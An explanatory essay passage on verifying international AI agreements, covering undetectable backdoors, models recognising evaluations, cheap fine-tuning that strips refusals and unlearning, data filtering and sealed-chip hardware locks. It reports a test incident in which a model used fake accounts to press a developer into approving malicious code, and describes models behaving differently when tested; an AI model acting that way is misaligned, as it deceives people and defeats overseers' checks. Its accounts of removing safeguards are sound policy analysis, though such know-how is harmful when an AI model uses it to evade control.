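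Such tools show only what is active while the model processes a particular text, so an inspector who wants to know whether the model would ever help with an attack has to supply a text that brings out that behaviour. Anthropic's researchers study their own models and have every record available. A foreign inspector would need similar access to the company's most valuable secret, and would have to persuade sceptical experts at home that the result was right.

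### Planted behaviour that no feasible test can find

Testing also has a theoretical limit. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that a dishonest developer could plant a backdoor that no feasible test would find. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a secret signal. Trying every possible input would reveal the backdoor, but the time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could finish.

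They proved this for two situations. In the first, the inspector can only submit inputs to the model and see its outputs. The result then applies to essentially any model that sorts inputs into categories, and no feasible search will find even one input on which the altered model and the unaltered one differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe and online banking relies on.

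If the inspector can read all the weights, the proof covers only certain simple models whose training starts from random numbers, and it assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard for any computer. It doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model, or that every planted behaviour is this well hidden, so a careless cheat might leave detectable traces.

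The proof also depends on the developer controlling the training, including the random numbers used in it. If the two sides generated those numbers together and inspectors recomputed parts of the run, they would prevent the second kind of backdoor as Goldwasser and colleagues constructed it. Inspectors therefore have reason to examine the training as well as the finished model. A state that receives only the weights, with no evidence of how they were trained, can't rule out a hidden behaviour by studying them.

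### Testing what the model does

An inspector can also give the model tasks and see how it performs, as IAEA inspectors sometimes verify secret equipment by watching it work. Hickey proposed a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after the treaty that let states fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory. Governments would test each other's models in agreed ways, starting among allies, and the owner would not have to reveal the weights.

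If a model carries out a difficult cyberattack in a test, it has that ability. But failing doesn't show that it lacks the ability, because the inspectors may have prompted it poorly or the owner may have trained it to fail. Hickey adds that fixed tests can miss risks that nobody anticipated, and that the answers may already be in the model's training data.

The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a B-52 is the same aircraft whether or not a satellite is overhead. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers had to program this, but AI models now often detect tests without anyone intending them to.

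UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of test cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. A model can suspect a test and still behave as usual, as Anthropic asks its models to do, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model behaved differently.

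Anthropic's own measure comes closer to capturing behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from an automated audit in which an investigator used interpretability tools to look for awareness of testing. The tools connected that awareness to a specific choice the model made in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32 percent for an earlier model, Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, an outsider can't correct the test results for the awareness.

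A recent incident shows how hard the correction is. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test was the cause. They were cooperating closely, whereas rival governments would have less information and more reason to assume the worst.

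The reasoning that models write out before they act has given inspectors some help, but it is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than its researchers had expected. If models stop writing down their suspicions that they are being tested, that awareness will also become harder to measure.

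### What partial evidence is worth

Arms control has never required certainty. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, not the result of a measurement. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

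Several weak tests can together give stronger evidence than one, if they are independent. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a banned ability, and has a test that would reveal it half the time. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 5 percent. After it passes three independent tests like this, the chance is about 1.4 percent, which some governments might accept. But if all three tests miss the ability for the same reason, perhaps because the model detects each of them, the chance stays at about 5 percent.

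Anthropic reasons this way about its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) gives four grounds for doubting that they have severe, pervasive faults that nobody has noticed, including experience with earlier models and the results of its tests. Anthropic argues that each ground alone makes such faults only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but that all four together make them "very unlikely". The report also lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken the evidence from its tests but not necessarily the other grounds.

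A treaty partner should therefore prefer evidence that can go wrong in different ways. Chip counts and slow links don't depend on how a model behaves in a test, and a hidden cable wouldn't affect the test's result. None of these would prove that a model is harmless, but together they might make a large secret programme difficult enough to deter a government from trying.

But collecting more evidence also exposes more secrets. Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave doubt, and opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand more access. Better AI makes this worse because it can extract more from the same data, including data an inspector stored years earlier. Daley proposes designing each check to release only the answer to the agreed question, and to let the inspected side confirm that it releases nothing else. Researchers have measured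 and reduced leaks of extra information in six limited tasks, but not across a whole inspection system facing a hostile state.

Daley also wants scientists from both sides to start testing the methods together before governments commit to positions. The scientists who prepared the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test ban tested methods together for about two decades. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, which could begin as separate national or unofficial exercises.

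## How cheaply an AI system can be changed after inspection

Even a jointly designed test describes a model only as it was on the day of the test. The owner may change the model after the inspectors leave, just as a submarine crew might unbolt a missile tube, so it matters how much a change would cost and whether anyone would notice. The US Air Force expected to pay about $150,000 to make each converted B-52H nuclear-capable again, while removing a restriction from a small AI model can cost a few dollars.

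### Three ways to restrict a model

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Unlearning alters a trained model to suppress its knowledge of a subject. A developer can also leave the subject out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

Most of the public evidence on how long these restrictions last comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It also applies to secret models, because the inspector is mainly worried about the owner, who has full access to the weights.

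Refusals are easy to remove. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models and scored each altered model from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. They counted a modification only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test, which excluded modifications that left a model willing to answer anything but too damaged to be much help. For every model, at least one modification met this condition and pushed the harmful-request score above 0.74, including for the five models with extra defences meant to prevent this.

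Hossain and colleagues also cite a review of such defences. Designers often reported that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning (a step is one small adjustment of the weights), but when outsiders tested them, the best lasted several hundred. An inspector should therefore be wary of an owner's figures for how durable a restriction is.

Unlearning has done little better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer consistently undo existing techniques. They tested a leading one, which scrambles the model's internal activity when a hazardous subject comes up. It soon failed even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. An owner could therefore restore a suppressed ability by accident, or restore it deliberately and claim it was an accident.

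### Leaving the subject out

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the remaining approach by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8 percent of the documents, including a lot of harmless biology. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

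The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects and much worse on questions about hazardous biology. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over about 10,000 steps, which took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. This largely failed, and the filtering lasted more than ten times as long under fine-tuning as the older safeguards had.

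The likely reason is that fine-tuning usually makes a shallow change to a model's behaviour and leaves its abilities intact, so a little more fine-tuning can undo the change. A model trained on filtered data lacks those abilities and has to learn the subject.

The model can still learn if it is given enough text. An owner who had kept the removed documents could train the model on all of them. If they were of average length, this would take about 8 percent as much computing as the original training. Far less would probably be enough, since many of the documents were harmless.

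The experiment also has limits. The models were small, the multiple-choice questions measured background knowledge instead of the ability to make a weapon, and the people who built the safeguard also tested it. Filtering also did not stop the models from answering well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding the scrambling technique prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages used together.

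| Method | What happens to the ability | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model keeps it but declines to use it | Several hundred steps of fine-tuning at most |
| Unlearning | The model keeps much of it in suppressed form | About the same, sometimes with harmless text |
| Leaving material out | The model never learns it | More than 10,000 steps in one experiment, or documents supplied with the question |

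### What the changes cost

The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 34 chip-hours, which would cost about $100 if renting a chip costs $3 an hour. An attack of 300 steps, which would be enough to undo many refusals, would take about one chip-hour, or $3.

The original training cost far more. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, or 2.3 × 10^22 operations for this model. An H100 doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 15,800 hours, which would cost $47,000 at the same rent.

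Leading models are much larger. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many. If the cost grows in proportion, 300 steps would take 400 chip-hours and cost $1,200, and the longest attack would cost about $41,000. These figures are rough, because nobody has shown that a model of this size needs the same number of steps, and K3 uses only some of its weights for each token, which should lower the cost. Either amount would still be well below the cost of reconverting one bomber.

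Commercial prices for fine-tuning are also low. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports paying OpenAI $17 and $38 to fine-tune its small model GPT-4o-mini on two ordinary text datasets. The resulting models were on average slightly safer than the original, although the results varied a lot, and OpenAI's log showed that it had run a safety check on them. A company that keeps its model's weights to itself can use such checks to guard against harmful changes by customers, but the checks don't protect a treaty partner from changes the company makes itself.

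The fine-tuning is also hard to detect. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours a month, and the fine-tuning uses 400, less than six millionths of the total. Inspectors who recomputed 300 randomly chosen pieces of that month's work would have about a 0.2 percent chance of finding it. Random checks that would probably expose a large secret training run are therefore almost useless here. A sensor that flags any training, like the one Kimpson tried on a single chip, would do better, but only at a site that isn't supposed to train models.

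To rearrange the pipes of a centrifuge plant, workers must enter the cascade hall, where an inspector may see them. Fine-tuning an AI model, by contrast, looks like ordinary work on the same chips and can take only a few hours.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model, in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model because it planned to publish the weights.

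Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which a model has to exploit real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent, so the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed. The older K3 had solved only 33.3 percent, so the released version was still far better at hacking than the model it replaced.

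The cuts did much less than the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because Moonshot did not start from scratch. Its Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top. The cuts applied only to the later stages, and K3 had already been trained on whatever its original data contained.

A developer can remove hazardous virology from a model and leave most other subjects intact, but a model that can find and fix a flaw in a program can already do much of what is needed to exploit one. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. The ability grew as Moonshot trained it on increasing amounts of general programming, along with some security material. Removing the rest of the hacking ability would probably have also removed much of the programming ability that customers wanted.

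Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending what freely available models can do. It did not claim to have made the model harmless, and it argued that open models also help people who defend software. By its count, an open model from its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so anyone who wanted a model that scored a few points higher could download that one.

The two scores show how much ability the cuts removed. They don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to bring that ability back.

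### Changes that leave the weights alone

If the owner fine-tunes the declared file, its hash changes, and an inspector who hashes the file again will see the new hash. Several other changes to the system don't affect the hash.

The simplest way to change an AI system after inspection is to copy the model and fine-tune the copy somewhere else, leaving the original for the inspectors. Taking plutonium out of a store leaves a shortfall in the accounts, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so no balance will show a loss. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of K3 takes up 5.6 terabytes, which a 400-gigabit-per-second link can carry in under two minutes.

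An owner can also change what surrounds the model. Companies give models instructions, documents, search engines, and programs that let them run code and correct their own mistakes. In *Deep Ignorance*, giving the model a passage was enough to get around the filtering without changing any weights. Common fine-tuning methods can also store their results in a small separate file that the computer loads alongside the original weights. A declaration therefore has to cover everything the chips load.

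More computing can also improve a system's results, because a model can often do better if it reasons for longer or tries again. If a model succeeds at a task in 10 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is 27 percent in three attempts and 88 percent in 20. Repeated attempts help most where success is easy to recognise, as when a program either breaks into a test machine or doesn't. An inspector who allowed three attempts, as Moonshot did in its hacking test, might badly underestimate what a patient owner with more chips could do.

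Legitimate updates also cause trouble because they are so frequent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, gives 16 July 2026 as the date Moonshot released K3. K3.1 Pro followed 99 days later. In that time the hacking score on Moonshot's test rose from 33 to 81 percent, although the company was trying to hold it down. The IAEA rechecks an operating plant about once a year, and New START's database came out every six months. An inspector on either schedule could have tested K3, reported the result, and missed that it was out of date by the autumn.

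Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. They thought this was probably feasible for 2024 models, given a few years of research. But such a refusal would be no harder to remove than other refusals unless something prevented the owner from changing the weights.

### Using hardware to hold software still

The main reply is that chips are physical objects, and changing them is slow and leaves marks. If chips would run only approved models, how hard it is to alter a model would depend on how hard it is to alter the chips.

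Attestation alone doesn't achieve that. A chip that signs a report of what it is running gives inspectors a record that is hard to forge, but the owner can still run something else. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a proposed device called FlexHEG that could also prevent this. It puts each AI chip, or a group of them, in a sealed enclosure with a small separate computer called a guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and its outside connections, so it can read and encrypt all data going in or out (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025).

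A rule that admits only approved models could work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each guarantee processor a secret signing key and seals the enclosure. Inspectors record the matching public key, which lets them check signatures but not make them.
2. The treaty parties test a model. If they approve it, they sign a list that contains the hashes of its weights and of the software that runs it.
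3. The owner sends the list to the guarantee processor, which accepts it only if enough of the named parties have signed and its version number is higher than the last one. Otherwise the owner could bring back an old list with a model that the parties had since rejected.
4. When the owner loads a model, the guarantee processor hashes the files and compares the results with the list. It lets matching files through to the AI chip and blocks the rest.
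5. While the model runs, the processor recomputes a small random share of the AI chip's work, in case somebody has swapped the model after loading.
6. The processor signs a certificate stating that the chip kept to the rule. The owner can give this to inspectors without showing them the weights.

Large models run on many chips at once, so the guarantee processors would encrypt the data that passes between enclosures to prevent any unsealed machine from joining in.

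The recomputing in step 5 need not take much processing power. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 identical processing units, and Petrie and Aarne point out that a guarantee processor needs only about 1/192 of the chip's computing power to double-check one of them. They guess that developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulation required it, and 20 percent if leaders strongly backed the idea. For an H100 that cost about $31,000, 2 percent is about $600.

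A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for checking past use if inspectors return to look for signs of tampering. A stronger, tamper-responsive enclosure permanently disables the chip before an intruder can reach the keys, which would let the owner make believable promises about future use.

Under New START, Russia's assurance about the converted bombers depended on visits, which stopped in 2020. Tamper-evident enclosures would also depend on visits. Chips that disabled themselves would be worth having because they would keep enforcing the rule after inspectors left, at least until the owner got past the enclosure or bought other chips. That continued enforcement would also make a government hesitate to install them in its most important data centres.

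### What both sides would have to trust

The two governments would have to trust the guarantee processor much as they would an information barrier for warheads. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the whole design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen processors. This should be easier than checking an AI chip, because a guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler. They also suggest putting three processors from different manufacturers in each enclosure and acting on the majority result. A single rigged processor could not then approve a forbidden model, although it might still be able to sabotage the chip.

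Both sides also have to trust the enclosure. When the report came out in April 2025, four devices on sale from IBM and Private Machines had the US government's highest rating for physical security. Nobody had publicly defeated their security, but somebody had defeated that of an older IBM device, and it was unclear how well the newer ones would withstand an attack by a state. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out a lot of heat.

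The signing keys are also a weak point. If every chip has its own key, one stolen key does limited damage, because inspectors would suspect a chip that signed for more work than it could do. A weakness that let the owner extract keys remotely would be much worse, because it could affect every chip at once.

Approval raises a political problem that better engineering won't solve. If both the United States and China have to sign each list, either can hold up the other's new models, including ones that fix a security flaw. If one signature is enough, each can approve its own models, and the lock restrains neither country. With a new version every 99 days, a 30-day test would delay each one by nearly a third of the time between versions. The parties could let owners make minor changes without approval, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning would look minor and could go through without it.

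A lock on an AI system can also be used against the country that owns the system. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) mentions proposals in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and each can stop development by withholding its key. Finke considered this a favourable case and planned for a world without it. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification device that can also enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each act of enforcement. That requirement protects a country from one hostile rival but not from a coalition.

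### How much of this exists

By April 2025, engineers had built one FlexHEG prototype, which measured a chip's power use. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on software that uses keys in existing processors to sign a record of how a developer trained a model.

The target was to have the devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Petrie and Aarne estimated that building the devices into new AI chips would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for leading work. By that estimate, sealed chips would replace older ones for leading work 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers started.

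Fitting the devices to existing chips would be quicker. One candidate is the network card, which connects AI chips to the rest of the data centre. Much of the data for a large job already passes through it, and companies other than the chip's maker can supply it. A retrofitted device is easier to separate from its chip, so it depends more on the enclosure.

Ansari describes a design with no separate processor. Engineers would scatter thousands of tiny locks through the AI chip itself, and each lock could stop part of the chip from working. Ten thousand locks of 40,000 transistors each would take up half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. A cheater would have to defeat a great many locks, whereas a guarantee processor is a single point of failure. But the locks are exposed across the chip's surface, and a single enclosure is easier to harden. Nobody has published figures for how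 much a guarantee processor would slow a chip down by handling all of its data.

In April 2026 Ansari still classed mechanisms of this kind as lacking working prototypes.

### Unlocked chips and public weights

A lock works only on the chip that has it. The world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips were sold without one, and a government that wanted to cheat could withhold some of them.

At two bytes per weight, a model the size of K3 would fit on just 70 hidden H100s, which cost about $2.2 million at 2025 prices and draw roughly 70 kilowatts. That is less than a hundredth of the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably find data centres. A small model like those in *Deep Ignorance* fits on one good gaming card. Hidden chips are less useful for training a leading model from scratch, which still takes thousands of them for months. Locks on the big sites would therefore restrict who can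 make such a model much more than who can alter or run one.

A government could also build a new site. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. Detecting a new site would require chip registries and satellites, since the locks would not help.

A later agreement cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro by 4 November 2026, and as Constantin notes, nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. Sealed chips could block an altered copy, but any unsealed machine with enough memory could run it. Secret weights pose a smaller version of the same problem because they can be stolen. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a closely monitored data centre. A stolen file is useless elsewhere if the owner trained the model on sealed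 chips and its weights have never left them unencrypted. Encrypting the weights later does not solve the problem if a readable copy already exists.

### What a lock would stop, show or miss

Assuming that the enclosures hold and the approved list is accurate, the effect of a lock depends on where the change takes place.

| Change | On a sealed chip | On other machines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the model or swapping it for another | Prevented | Missed |
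| Copying the weights | Prevented if they were always encrypted | Missed |
| New instructions, documents or tools | Missed, unless the list covers them | Missed |
| More computing per answer | Revealed, or limited if the rule counts operations | Missed |
| Opening the enclosure | Revealed, or the chip stops working | Does not apply |
| Behaviour planted before approval | Missed | Missed |

The locks would most hinder the cheapest way to cheat, which is to fine-tune a declared model on the chips that serve it. Without locks, this costs perhaps $1,200 for a very large model and leaves little trace. With them, the owner would have to open enclosures one by one, which would take almost three years for 1,000 chips if a skilled team needed a day for each. The software would then be harder to change back than the converted B-52Hs.

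New tools are the hardest case. An agreement could require approval for the instructions and programs around a model, but hardly for every document a user might supply, because reading new documents is much of what people use models for. The guarantee processor could measure how long the chip works on each answer, but could not detect whether a long answer concerned a proof or a cyberattack.

Locks would also do nothing about a fault present from the start. If a developer had planted a hidden behaviour and the tests had missed it, the chips would check the model's hash each time, run it, and protect the hidden behaviour from change along with the rest of the model.
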